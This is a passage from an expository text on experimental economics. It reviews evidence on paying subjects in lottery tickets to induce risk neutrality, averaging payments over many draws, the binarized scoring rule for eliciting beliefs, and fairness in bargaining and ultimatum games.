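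Auction tests are less informative about bidders who never work out the trade-off between the chance of winning and the profit from winning. Someone who always bids $1 less than the object's value will have an overbidding slope of 0.25 whether paid in money or lottery tickets. The tickets are meant to change bidders' preferences, but they don't help bidders calculate what to bid. Some subjects also bid zero or their full value when their value is so low that they have little to gain, and these bids affect the fitted line.

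Larger samples and better training would help with some of these problems, but any test with rivals requires a theory of what bidders expect from one another. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) avoided this requirement in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* by having subjects choose individually between lotteries.

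## Tests of the procedure in choices between lotteries

When a person chooses between two lotteries that pay in tickets, the experimenter can calculate which gives the better chance of the prize. Anyone who wants the prize and understands the tickets should pick that lottery. Tests of this kind go back to 1986, a year after the first auction test. The procedure succeeded almost completely in some tests and did worse than paying in money in others.

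### Making people bold or cautious

Berg, Daley and co-workers introduced the general form of the procedure in a 1986 paper and tested it there. They tried to make some subjects risk seeking and others risk averse by using different curves to convert points into a chance of winning. Subjects chose between pairs of bets with the same average number of points but different variance, or spread. Berg and colleagues describe the results in their later review.

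Suppose one bet is a coin flip for 2 points or none, and the other is a coin flip for 1.2 points or 0.8. Both average one point. If the chance of winning the prize is (points/2)², the first bet gives a 50 percent chance and the second gives 26 percent. If the chance is √(points/2), the first gives 50 percent and the second gives 70 percent. Subjects who ignored the conversion and treated points as money would choose the same bet under both formulas.

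The subjects responded to the curves. Those with the cautious curve chose the low-variance bet most of the time, and for some pairs all of them did. Those with the bold curve nearly always took the riskier bet. The second group's choices are better evidence, because people are usually cautious with money, so many in the first group would probably have chosen the safer bet anyway.

In a second task, the experimenters asked subjects for the lowest price at which they would sell a bet, then drew an offer at random. If the offer was higher than the subject's price, the subject sold the bet for the offered amount. Otherwise, the subject played the bet. A subject does best by naming what the bet is worth to them, for the same reason that bidding one's own value is best in a second-price auction. A risk-neutral subject should name the bet's average payoff, a risk-averse subject less, and a risk-seeking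 subject more.

The predicted gap between the two groups' prices grows with the variance of the gamble. With the curves above, a coin flip for 2 points or none is worth 1.41 points to a perfectly bold subject and 0.50 to a perfectly cautious one. A flip for 1.2 or 0.8 is worth 1.02 and 0.99, so even perfect control would produce almost the same prices. In the experiment, the two groups' average prices moved further apart as variance rose. Berg and colleagues add that in 1998 Prasnikar found the predicted differences for a much larger set of gambles.

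These tests show that tickets can change what people choose, sometimes against their usual inclination. They are less informative about how closely choices match the curve. For example, a bold subject who sold the first bet for 1.2 points would count as a success in a comparison of the two groups, although the price implied by the curve is 1.41.

### Worse than money

In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1995) had two groups of subjects choose between lotteries and put values on them, one paid in tickets and the other in money. The group paid in tickets departed significantly further from risk neutrality.

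The tedium of working out averages can't fully explain why subjects failed to maximise their tickets. When subjects had easy access to each lottery's average payoff and its mean absolute deviation (the average distance of its results from that average), the gap between those paid in money and those paid in tickets grew. The information may have helped the money group more than the ticket group, or it may have made the ticket group worse. Seeing a figure for spread may even have encouraged subjects to worry about it, although spread in tickets doesn't affect the chance of winning.

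Selten and colleagues looked for known regularities in how people choose between gambles and found them at least as often with tickets as with money, so the subjects were not choosing at random either. They seem to have applied their usual habits to a task where those habits no longer made sense.

Kirchkamp, Reiss and Sadrieh (2008) later suggested an explanation in *A pure variation of risk in private-value auctions*: tickets make the session feel very risky because subjects learn whether they have won only after their last decision, in a single draw for everything. The timing would not matter to someone who reduced all the lotteries to one overall chance, but other subjects might become more cautious about tickets than about small sums of money.

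The paper appeared in a journal in 1999, and according to Oechssler and Sofianos, experimenters then all but stopped using the procedure.

### One choice for each person

Tests in which subjects face no rivals can still give misleading results if the experimenter pays for one of many choices at random. Harrison and colleagues explain that this practice relies on the independence axiom, which requires that a person who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it when both are mixed with the same third lottery. The axiom matters here because random selection mixes each choice with all the others in the session.

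People often violate this axiom. Many would take $30 for sure over an 80 percent chance of $45. If the choice is one of 20 and the experimenter will pay for only one, picked at random, the options become a 5 percent chance of $30 and a 4 percent chance of $45, and many of the same people now prefer the chance of $45. Harrison and Swarthout (2012) found in *The Independence Axiom and the Bipolar Behaviorist* that choices differ between subjects paid for a single choice and subjects paid for one of many.

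In theory, this problem should not affect subjects paid in tickets. If every choice is for the same two prizes, the overall chance of winning is the average of the chances from all the choices, so the subject does best by making each chance as large as possible. This argument assumes reduction and monotonicity, which the procedure needs anyway, but not independence. The problem can still affect subjects paid in money, so researchers who compare tickets with money under random selection could mistake a change in how the money group behaves for an effect of tickets.

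In their 2013 test, Harrison and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each subject one choice and paying for it. Subjects who chose between lotteries for money were generally risk averse, while those who chose between lotteries for tickets were significantly closer to risk neutral. When they let subjects make several choices and paid for one chosen at random, they again found a significant shift. So random selection alone can't explain why others found no effect.

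With only one choice from each person, researchers can compare how often two groups pick the option with the higher average payoff, but they can't tell which individuals are risk neutral, because a mildly risk-averse person may also pick that option when paid in money. In a later abstract, Harrison and colleagues write that the procedure "works robustly to induce risk neutrality" when subjects have one task. The design supports only the weaker claim in their 2013 abstract, which reports a significant shift toward risk neutrality.

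### Imitating large stakes

Dickhaut and several co-workers used the procedure for another purpose in *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* (2013). Charles Holt and Susan Laury had found in 2002 that people choose more cautiously between lotteries when the sums are large, so an experiment with small payoffs may be a poor guide to decisions about large sums. Dickhaut and co-workers reasoned that a suitable curve for converting points into chances of winning could make subjects as cautious about points as other people are about large sums. Their subjects' choices at low stakes resembled those of Holt and Laury's subjects at high stakes.

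This is useful to an experimenter with a small budget, though a resemblance between groups is again a weaker result than control over each person. Holt and Laury's subjects differed in how cautious they were. If everyone in the imitation has the same curve and chooses according to it, everyone should make the same choices. An imitation that also reproduced the original differences in caution would mean that subjects' own attitudes were still affecting their choices.

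Holt and Laury's task has become one of the two standard ways to measure attitudes to risk. Subjects choose between a safer option A and a riskier option B in each of ten rows. The amounts stay the same from row to row, while the chance of getting the higher amount rises from 10 percent to 100 percent. Almost everyone should begin with A and switch to B at some point, and a more cautious person switches later.

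### The Heidelberg experiment

Oechssler and Sofianos gave 119 students this task and the choice among four lotteries described earlier, a version of a task by Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman. In the ten-row task, option A gave 40 or 32 tickets and option B gave 77 or 2. Each ticket again carried a 1 percent chance of €5, so a student who wanted the prize should have chosen A in the first four rows and B in the other six.

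| Row | Chance of the higher amount | Average tickets from A | Average tickets from B | Expected cost of the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 34.4 | 24.5 | 2.5 cents |
| 4 | 40% | 35.2 | 32.0 | 0.8 cents |
| 5 | 50% | 36.0 | 39.5 | 0.9 cents |
| 6 | 60% | 36.8 | 47.0 | 2.6 cents |
| 7 | 70% | 37.6 | 54.5 | 4.2 cents |

The costs in the last column are so small because each row had only a 1 in 20 chance of affecting a student's payment. A coin decided which task counted, and a die then picked one of the ten rows. A student paid for the ten-row task went through four random draws, which determined the task, the row, the number of tickets and the prize.

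Few students made the choices that gave them the best chance of winning. Among the four lotteries, 41 of the 119 students (34 percent) chose the one with the best chance, while 69 chose a safer one and nine chose the riskiest. In the ten-row task, Oechssler and Sofianos excluded nine students who switched between A and B more than once. Of the remaining 110, only 19 (17 percent) changed to B immediately after the fourth row, which was the right choice. Ten changed earlier and 81 changed later. Only 11 of the 110 made the right choice in both tasks.

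The difference between 34 and 17 percent could arise even if students understood both tasks equally well, because a narrower range of preferences leads to the "risk-neutral" choices in the ten-row task. Suppose again that students treated tickets as money and valued t tickets at t raised to some power. Anyone with a power between about 0.51 and 1.11 would choose the "risk-neutral" lottery out of the four, but only those with a power between about 0.85 and 1.14 would make the risk-neutral choices in all ten rows. A student who picked one of the four lotteries at random would also choose the risk-neutral one a quarter of the time.

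Other details suggest that many students treated tickets as money. Students who were more cautious in one task tended to be more cautious in the other. The correlation was weak (0.20 in absolute value), but if tickets had given everyone the same attitude to risk, students' caution would not have differed at all. Women chose significantly safer lotteries than men in the four-lottery task, and the difference was in the same direction in the ten-row task (p = 0.059). Researchers often find this difference when they pay in money, and the procedure should have removed it.

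### A comparison without random assignment

To find out whether tickets had at least moved students toward risk neutrality, Oechssler and Sofianos compared them with students who had done the tasks for money in earlier studies in the same laboratory. In the five studies that used the same ten rows but different payment sizes, between 15 and 26 percent of subjects made the risk-neutral choices, compared with 17 percent of those paid in tickets. After pooling the 947 money-paid subjects with usable choices, they found no significant difference in where the two groups switched from A to B (p = 0.33). Three studies had used different versions of the four-lottery task, and 19, 30 and 31 percent of their subjects made the risk-neutral choice, but the 19 percent came from a list of 11 lotteries, which leaves more room for error.

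Dividing one group of students at random between tickets and money would have been better. The earlier studies took place over several years, for different sums and alongside different tasks. Some of the ticket group had just finished an unrelated experiment when they agreed to stay for this one. The results of the money studies also differed from one another by as much as 11 percentage points, so differences between studies could easily hide a modest effect of tickets.

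The comparison is imprecise because only 110 people did the task for tickets, although many more did it for money. With a sample that small, the true share of risk-neutral subjects among those paid in tickets could be anywhere from about 11 to 25 percent. In the five money studies, weighted by size, the share was about 21 percent. If tickets turned some fraction of the other 79 percent into perfect maximisers and left the rest unchanged, that fraction could not be much more than a twentieth. If we start instead from the lowest money study, at 15 percent, it could be about an eighth. The comparison can't rule out a small effect, but it is hard to reconcile with a procedure that works as intended for most people.

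In their 2019 paper, Oechssler and Sofianos concluded that the procedure made no noticeable difference and was not worth the trouble. In 2021 they published a more cautious version with Oliver Kirchkamp as a third author. They still found that fewer than half of the participants behaved as if risk neutral, and that the results did not differ significantly from those of standard experiments. But they also fitted a structural model, a set of equations for how people choose, and found "modest evidence" that tickets might move people slightly toward risk neutrality.

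Such a model can detect effects that a count of risk-neutral choices misses. For example, a student who would switch to B after the seventh row for money and after the sixth for tickets is less cautious with tickets, but counts as risk averse both times. But the model's results depend on whether its equations describe people's choices correctly.

### Shifting a group and controlling each person

Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers asked different questions. Harrison and colleagues asked whether tickets move a group toward risk neutrality on average. Oechssler and Sofianos asked first whether tickets make each person risk neutral, as the theory requires. Tickets could shift the group average without making everyone risk neutral, and the modest effect in the 2021 model would fit both results.

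The finding that tickets are worse than money may still be compatible with an average shift toward risk neutrality. Suppose a lottery pays 50 on average and everyone paid in money values it at 45. Among subjects paid in tickets, half value it at 40 and half at 60. Their average value is 50, which is risk neutral, but each of them is 10 away from neutrality instead of 5. Something like this may have happened in the auctions, where many experienced ticket bidders acted as if they were risk seeking. Whether it also happened in Selten and colleagues' experiment depends on whether their subjects erred in both directions.

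Berg's results are harder to fit in, because nearly all of the subjects with the bold curve took the riskier bets, which is much more than a slight shift. The curve itself may be the reason. When each ticket adds 1 percentage point to the chance of winning, a subject can forget about the conversion and treat tickets as small amounts of money. A curve that makes the second point worth three times as much as the first is harder to ignore. The gains from choosing correctly were also larger in such a task. In the example with the squared curve, the right bet raises the chance of winning from 26 to 50 percent, whereas in the fifth row of the Heidelberg task the right option raises it from 36 to 39.5 percent. None of these studies varied the curve and the gains separately, so this explanation remains a guess.

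A slight shift may be enough when an experimenter gives two groups tickets in order to compare two sets of market rules, but, as in the auctions, it is not enough to test a theory of what each person does.

### Paying the average of many draws

Another method removes most of the risk instead of changing people's attitudes to it. The subject makes one decision, and the experimenter plays it out many times and pays the subject the average result. If one play has variance σ², the average of m independent plays has variance σ²/m. With 50 plays, the typical distance from the expected payoff falls to about a seventh.

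If the amounts in the fifth row of the ten-row task are in euros, option A pays €40 or €32 and option B pays €77 or €2, each with equal chances. Someone with square-root utility who plays once values A the same as a sure €35.89 and B the same as a sure €25.95, and so chooses A. If the same person receives the average of 50 plays, B becomes worth about €39.32 and A almost exactly €36, so the person chooses B, as a risk-neutral person would. Averaging changes the choice without changing the person's utility function, and it involves no second lottery to combine with the first.

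Kirchkamp, Reiss and Sadrieh (2008), in *A pure variation of risk in first-price auctions*, tried this with 214 subjects in Magdeburg. Subjects bid in pairs, each with a value between 50 and 100 units of laboratory money. In each of 12 rounds, a subject wrote down a bid for each of six possible values, and the computer filled in the bids for the values between them. In three of the four groups, the computer then ran 50 auctions with the same bids but new random values, and showed subjects all the results. It paid one group for one of those auctions, another for ten and another for all 50. Because all three groups saw the results of 50 auctions, any difference in bidding should come from how many auctions they were paid for.

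With two bidders, the risk-neutral bid is halfway between 50 and the bidder's own value.

| Bidder's value | Risk-neutral bid | Average bid, 1 auction paid | Average bid, 10 paid | Average bid, 50 paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 47.8 | 43.9 | 45.1 |
| 60 | 55 | 57.0 | 52.6 | 54.2 |
| 80 | 65 | 73.9 | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| 100 | 75 | 89.6 | 82.2 | 82.0 |

At the highest value, paying for all 50 auctions removed about half of the overbidding. Kirchkamp and colleagues also measured the average squared distance between each bid and the risk-neutral bid, which fell 45.5 percent, from 104.4 with one paid auction to 56.9 with 50. With ten paid auctions it was 111.9, even though the average bids were almost the same as with 50. Paying for ten auctions was enough to shift the average bid, but individual bids stayed widely scattered around it.

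The method did not bring every bid closer to the theory's prediction. At the lowest value, subjects bid further below the prediction when the experimenters paid for 50 auctions than when they paid for one. This mistake loses them little money, since a bidder with the lowest possible value has almost no chance of a profit.

The later version of the study, with 430 subjects in all, added second-price auctions to test whether being paid for 50 auctions lowers bids for some reason unrelated to risk. Attitudes to risk should not matter in second-price auctions, and paying for more of them did not change the bids. Risk aversion therefore seems to account for part of the overbidding in first-price auctions. The 7 units of overbidding that remained at the highest value need another explanation, such as the pleasure of winning, because little risk was left to avoid.

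Averaging has also worked in choices between lotteries. Niemeyer, Reiss and Sadrieh (2013), in *Reducing risk in experimental games and individual choice*, used Holt and Laury's task and paid subjects the average of many draws from the lottery they chose. Oechssler and Sofianos report that most of these subjects behaved as if risk neutral. Only 17 percent of the Heidelberg students did so in the same kind of task with tickets.

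The method works only if the experimenter can replay a decision many times, which is easy with a lottery or a list of bids but difficult with a conversation between two bargainers. If people sometimes look risk averse because lotteries are complicated to evaluate, averaging the payment won't necessarily make the evaluation easier. The method also can't make traders risk seeking, because averaging removes the risk.

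## Lottery payment for stated beliefs

Experimenters often need to know what subjects believe as well as what they want. A high bid in an auction may come from a wish to win or from a mistaken idea of what rivals will bid. Many experimenters therefore ask subjects to state probabilities and pay them more for accurate ones. By the time experimenters had largely given up on lottery tickets as a general way to control attitudes to risk, they had started using them to pay for stated beliefs, and this narrower use became popular.

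### Why cautious people report closer to 50 percent

Suppose a subject states a probability q that a ball drawn from a cage will be red. Under the quadratic scoring rule, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, the subject loses points in proportion to the square of the error. The score is

100 × [1 − (1 − q)²] if the ball is red, and

100 × [1 − q²] if it is not.

A subject who thinks red has a 30 percent chance, and says so, earns 51 points if the ball is red and 91 if it isn't. The average is 0.3 × 51 + 0.7 × 91 = 79 points. A report of 50 percent earns 75 points either way. For any true belief π, the average score is

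100 × [1 − π(1 − π) − (q − π)²]

The report affects only the last term, which disappears when q = π, so a risk-neutral subject should report honestly.

But if each point is worth 50 cents, the honest report pays $25.50 or $45.50, while a report of 50 percent pays $37.50 for certain. A risk-averse subject will therefore move the report toward 50. Harrison and colleagues calculate that one moderately risk-averse person would do best to report 34 percent instead of 30, and 66 instead of 70. An extremely risk-averse person would report close to 50 regardless of belief. An experimenter who receives a report of 34 can't tell whether the subject believes 34 or believes 30 and has adjusted the report.

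Paying in lottery tickets should solve this problem. If each point adds 1 percentage point to the chance of winning $50, the honest report wins 79 percent of the time and a report of 50 wins 75 percent of the time. Anyone who wants the prize and judges each report by its overall chance of winning should prefer the honest one.

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, gave the method its usual name and a convenient form. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the subject's squared error is smaller than that number. If the ball is red, a subject who reported a 30 percent chance of red has a squared error of 0.7², or 0.49, and so wins 51 percent of the time. The chances of winning are the same as with tickets. An experimenter can also use the rule to ask for an average or a median by measuring the error differently.

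### Tickets compared with money

The first tests favored the binarized rule. In a draft of the article that they first circulated in 2009, Hossain and Okui describe an experiment with 153 students at Hokkaido University. The students saw how many of the 100 balls in an urn were each color and stated the probability of a particular draw, once for money and once under the binarized rule. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 13.0 percentage points when students were paid in money and 10.3 under the binarized rule. More risk-averse students distorted their reports more when paid in money, but not under the binarized rule, as the theory predicts.

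The binarized reports still differed significantly from the true probabilities. When the true probability rose by 10 points, reports rose by an average of 9.2 points, compared with 8.4 for money. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) write in *Replication* that Hossain and Okui's published analysis dropped the worst 5 percent of reports, along with any that were more than 20 points off and did not lie between the true probability and 50.

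Erkal and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 120 students in Melbourne and excluded no data. They compared students who started with the binarized rule to students who started with money, so nobody in the comparison had yet seen both. For urns that were not evenly split, the average error was 10 points under the binarized rule and 13 under money. Among risk-averse students, the average errors were 9 and 15 points.

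In both experiments the students could read the correct answer on the screen. Harrison and colleagues tested a more realistic case, in which 138 subjects watched a cage of 100 red and white balls spin ten times and then estimated the percentage that were red. Each subject made one report, paid either in money (up to $50) or in lottery tickets for a $50 prize. Reports paid in tickets were further from 50 on average (18.7 points, compared with 14.2 for money) and closer to the true percentage (12.8 points away, compared with 15.2). Both differences are expected if tickets remove the effect of risk aversion.

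All of these experiments compare one payment with another, so none can show whether subjects would have done at least as well without studying the payment. An average error of 10 points is also large for people who only had to copy a number from the screen.

### Withholding the numbers

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, varied what subjects knew about the binarized rule. In each of ten rounds, students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and read the chance, such as 3 in 10, that the red one would be selected. They then stated how likely red was. The prize was $8, and every student read that an accurate guess would give the best chance of winning it.

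One group also saw their chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue, displayed on the screen as they moved a slider to choose a report. Another group had the same display and a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third group saw no figures but read how the prize draw worked. The computer would draw two random numbers, and the student would win if the urn was red and the report was above the smaller number, or if the urn was blue and the report was below the larger one. This gives the same chances as the quadratic formula, though few people would notice. The instructions told the last group nothing about the rule except that accuracy was best. Each group had about 60 students.

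| What students learned about the rule | Wrong reports when the chance was 50% | Wrong reports at other chances | Reports moved toward 50% at other chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the numbers | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| All the numbers and a calculator | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| How the draw worked, without numbers | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Only that accuracy was best | 23.8% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

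Students who saw all the numbers gave the wrong probability 41.5 percent of the time, and their wrong answers were off by an average of 16.7 points. Of these students, 15 percent were right in all ten rounds, compared with 50 percent of those who knew only that accuracy was best. Danz and colleagues measured risk aversion separately and found that it did not predict who misreported.

What the student sees on the screen helps explain the errors. If the chance of red is 80 percent and the student reports it honestly, the screen shows a 96 percent chance of winning if the urn is red and 36 percent if it is blue. Moving the slider to 70 changes these to 91 and 51. The student sees a gain of 15 points and a loss of 5, and has to remember that the loss is four times as likely to apply. The overall chance of winning falls only from 84 to 83 percent. One percentage point of $8 is 8 cents, and each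 report had a 1 in 15 chance of counting for payment, so the mistake cost about half a cent on average.

One student chose 50 percent "because you get a 75% chance of getting the $8 anyways". Another thought that 75 percent on both sides gave the best chance of making the most money, which is a game-form misconception. Like the Heidelberg students who picked the lottery whose worst result was better, both gave up some chance of winning to make their chances even, which brought them no extra money.

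Danz and colleagues attribute 38 percent of the wrong reports at chances other than 50 to the task itself, since that many remained when students saw no numbers. They attribute about 25 percent to trouble reducing the two lotteries, because the calculator removed that share, and the remaining 37 percent to something else about the incentives. The 25 percent is probably too low, because the calculator mainly helped students who did well on a test of careful reasoning, and many of the others may have kept struggling with the same problem.

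A further group of 60 started without numbers, but after each round saw the chance of winning that their reports had given them. Learning about the incentives made reports worse here too, as the error rate rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.1 percent in the last two. In those last two rounds, at chances other than 50, 27.5 percent of reports had moved toward the nearer extreme (0 or 100) and only 8.7 percent toward 50. Danz and colleagues count the result as more evidence of a pull toward 50, but their own figures don't support that. The feedback may have encouraged more extreme reports, because it covered only the urn that had been selected. That was usually the likelier urn, for which a more extreme report gives a better chance of winning.

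### Behavioral incentive compatibility

Economists call a payment rule incentive compatible if the people it is meant for do best by reporting truthfully. They normally prove this from assumptions about how people choose. Danz and colleagues argue that a rule should also be behaviorally incentive compatible, meaning that its incentives lead actual people to report truthfully. They propose two minimum conditions. People should report more truthfully when they are told about the incentives, and most people who choose among the incentives alone should pick the option that is best in theory.

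The binarized rule fails the first condition in the experiments above. To test the second, Danz and colleagues removed the question about beliefs. They showed 162 people eleven pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket, with the same chances of winning $8 as in the belief task. The red ticket had a 20 percent chance of counting in one decision and a 30 percent chance in the other. At 20 percent, the best pair gave a 36 percent chance of winning if the red ticket counted and a 96 percent chance if the blue one did, or 84 percent overall.

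Most people did not choose the best pair. When red had a 20 percent chance, 50.6 percent of them moved toward the pair with equal chances and 19.8 percent moved the other way, so at most 30 percent can have picked the best one. When red had a 30 percent chance, the limit was 43 percent. Nobody had told them which pair was best and, again, choosing the pair next to it cost at most 8 cents, so some of these failures are trivial. But if most people would choose a different payment when they see the payment on its own, it can hardly be what makes them report truthfully.

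Other rules have the same problem as the binarized rule. When Danz and colleagues tested the ordinary quadratic rule online, showing subjects the incentives raised wrong reports from 25.6 to 39.2 percent. Sun (2022) found in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* that showing the incentives also increased wrong reports under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. In that mechanism, the experimenter draws a random chance of winning. If it is higher than the probability the subject stated, the subject receives that chance. Otherwise, the subject bets on the event.

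### When the bias changes a conclusion

Shaded reports can affect more than the measurement of beliefs. In 2007, Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund found that men were more likely than women who performed equally well to choose competitive pay for adding up numbers, partly because the men were more confident. Danz and colleagues repeated the study online with 142 students and asked each student, under the binarized rule, how likely they were to have come first in a group of four.

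Among students who saw no numbers, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Controlling for confidence reduced the gender gap in choosing competition from 26 points to 15. Among students who saw the numbers, the confidence gap was 4 points and not statistically significant, and controlling for confidence did not reduce the gap in choosing competition. A researcher with only the second set of results would conclude that confidence did not help explain the gender gap in competing.

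The samples were small, with groups of 74 and 68 students. The two confidence gaps differ by about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could explain the difference. We also don't know what the students really believed. The example is convincing mainly because the results without numbers match the 2007 study and the results with numbers shift in the direction expected from the urn experiments.

### Later checks

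Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the data from Pittsburgh and confirmed the bias toward 50. Their reanalysis makes an error in the original analysis unlikely, but it adds no new subjects. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, collected new data by asking people at a conference about the UK National Lottery, but he recruited only eight of the 140 participants he had hoped for.

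Better independent evidence comes from online experiments that include people who are not paid for accuracy. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the binarized rule and the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism with simply asking people for their beliefs. Both payment rules took people more time and effort, and neither clearly improved accuracy. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than simply asking. People who were good at reasoning about probability did better than others under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, but not under the binarized rule.

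*Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021), an earlier online study, asked people to report probabilities that the experimenter had given them. It found no difference in average accuracy between the same two rules and a flat fee, so the harm may depend on the setting or on how the experimenter explains the rule. Neither online study found that paying for accuracy clearly improved reports of known probabilities.

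These results are compatible with the favorable ones. The binarized rule can work better than paying for accuracy in money and still work worse when the payment is explained than when it is not. In Pittsburgh, the rate and size of the errors imply that students who saw the numbers missed by roughly 9 points on average at chances other than 50, close to the 10 points in Melbourne. Without the numbers, the average miss was 3 or 4 points.

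### Following the instruction

The most accurate students in Pittsburgh could not work out how their reports affected their pay, which violates saliency, one of Smith's conditions for control. Even so, 72 percent of these students said they understood how the experimenters would calculate their pay, and only one of the 60 asked to see the details.

They may have wanted the $8 and trusted the experimenter's statement that accuracy was the way to get it. In that case the money still mattered, but they were following the experimenter's advice and the formula had no effect. Or they may have reported the probability because someone asked them to, as people usually do when a question is easy and they have no reason to lie. Unpaid people online also report accurately, which suggests that this second motive is often enough. An experimenter could try to separate the two motives by hiding the formula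 and varying the prize, since a larger prize should matter only to people who report accurately for the money.

Either way, a truthful report does not show that the payment produced it. This matters most when an honest answer takes effort. A willingness to follow instructions is enough for copying "3 in 10" from a screen, but it might not be enough to make people think hard about a rival's next move. Danz and colleagues have some evidence on this, because their students also had to revise their estimates after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn. Seeing the incentives did not help with this harder question either. Among students who saw them, 33 percent of the revised estimates were more than 15 points from the correct answer, compared with 25 to 28 percent in most of the other groups.

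Experimenters who want the payment itself to encourage honesty can ask a cruder question. Under the binarized rule, someone who thinks red has a 30 percent chance loses only 4 percentage points of winning chance by reporting 50 percent. If the experimenter instead asks which color is more likely and pays $8 for a correct answer, the same person expects a 70 percent chance of winning by saying blue and a 30 percent chance by saying red. The gain from honesty is now 40 percentage points, ten times as large, and can be understood without a formula. However, the experimenter learns only that the person thinks red has less than a 50 percent chance.

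## Fairness, generosity and honesty against assigned payoffs

Students who stated their beliefs truthfully without knowing how the experimenters would calculate their pay may have disliked lying. If so, a homegrown motive helped the experimenters. In many other experiments, subjects' own motives lead them to turn down money, give it away or settle for less than they could get, often because of what someone else will receive. Smith had warned that subjects who compare their payoffs with other people's could weaken the experimenter's control over preferences through induced value, and bargaining experiments provide many examples.

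### Sharing tickets for unequal prizes

Roth and Malouf's lottery tickets could control bargainers' attitudes to risk, but not how they felt about each other's winnings. In the 1979 experiment, pairs of players exchanged typed messages and proposals through computer terminals, without knowing who the other player was. If they did not agree in time, neither got any tickets.

When one prize is $1.25 and the other $3.75, Nash's theory still predicts an equal split of the tickets. Players who wanted equal expected winnings would instead give 75 percent of the tickets to the player with the $1.25 prize, because each could then expect to win 94 cents. Eleven pairs knew both prizes, while in eight other pairs each player knew only his or her own. The table shows player 1's percentage of the tickets minus player 2's.

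| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Most that player 2 could take | Average gap, both prizes known | Average gap, only own prize known | Gap that equalises expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 | 0 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 100% | 34.6 | −2.5 | 50 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 | 50 |

If the players shared out all the tickets, a gap of 34.6 points means a split of about 67 to 33. The player with the smaller prize could then expect 84 cents and the other $1.23, compared with 63 cents and $1.88 under an equal split. But few pairs agreed on this average split. Roth (1986) reports in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that some agreements clustered around equal tickets and others around equal expected winnings.

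Players who know both prizes can also write messages about them, so the difference might have come from the extra arguments available to them. Roth, Malouf and J. Keith Murnighan tested this in 1981 by stating the prizes in chips, which had a money value. As Roth and Schoumaker describe it, some players learned how many chips the other's prize contained but not what those chips were worth. These players could complain about unequal chips as easily as about unequal dollars, yet they split the tickets about equally. Agreements favored the player with the smaller prize only when both players knew the money values.

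Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then varied what players knew about the prizes, which were $20 for one player and $5 for the other. When the $5 player knew both prizes, some agreements clustered around an equal split of the lottery tickets and others around 80 percent for the $5 player, which gives each player an expected $4. When only the $20 player knew both prizes, agreements stayed around the equal split.

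Generosity does not explain this pattern well. A $20 player who wanted equal winnings and knew the other player's prize was only $5 could have offered extra tickets. Players seem to have increased the inequality when they could gain from it.

Players with the $5 prize who knew both prizes got better terms when they reached agreement, but they failed to agree more often. According to *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides, 33 percent of pairs failed to agree when only the $5 player knew both prizes and neither player knew how much the other knew, compared with 8 percent when neither knew the other's prize. Roth explains that the $20 player might honestly doubt that the other's prize was only $5, and the $5 player could not tell whether this doubt was a bluff. The additional failures canceled out the better terms, so $5 players who knew both prizes earned no more on average than those who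 didn't.

Bargainers who care only about their own winnings might behave in this way if they expect the other side to insist on equal money. Roth and Schoumaker tested this explanation with prizes of $40 and $10. Players believed they were bargaining with other people, but their opponent in the first 15 games was a computer. It got some pairs used to an equal split of the tickets and others used to a split that gave the $10 player about 80 percent. The players then bargained with one another for ten games and could see how their opponents had done in the last few games against the computer. Groups with different expectations continued to reach different agreements, although the prizes and rules were the same.

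These results count against Nash's theory, but they do not show that the payments failed to control what players wanted. The prediction depends on two assumptions, that players care only about their own payoffs and that nothing except those payoffs affects what they agree on. Either could be wrong. To find out what one person wants, an experimenter needs a decision whose consequences don't depend on what anyone else does next.

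### Refusing an offer

In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who wants only money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should offer the smallest amount possible.

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum game experiment in 1982. Its 21 proposers divided sums of 4 or 10 German marks. Falk reports in the lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics* that they offered 37 percent on average and that seven offered half. When subjects played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

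Thousands of later experiments have given similar results. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, put the usual average offer at 40 to 50 percent of the sum being divided. Responders almost always accept such offers and rarely accept offers well below 20 percent. A 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders refused 16 percent of positive offers.

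The proposers' offers are weaker evidence of fairness than the responders' refusals. If an offer of 40 percent is certain to be accepted, the proposer keeps 60 percent. An offer of 20 percent would leave the proposer 80 percent, so it earns more on average only if more than three quarters of responders accept it. Far fewer do, so even a completely selfish proposer should offer about 40 percent. Responders have no selfish reason to refuse, because the players are anonymous, they play only once, and accepting always pays more.

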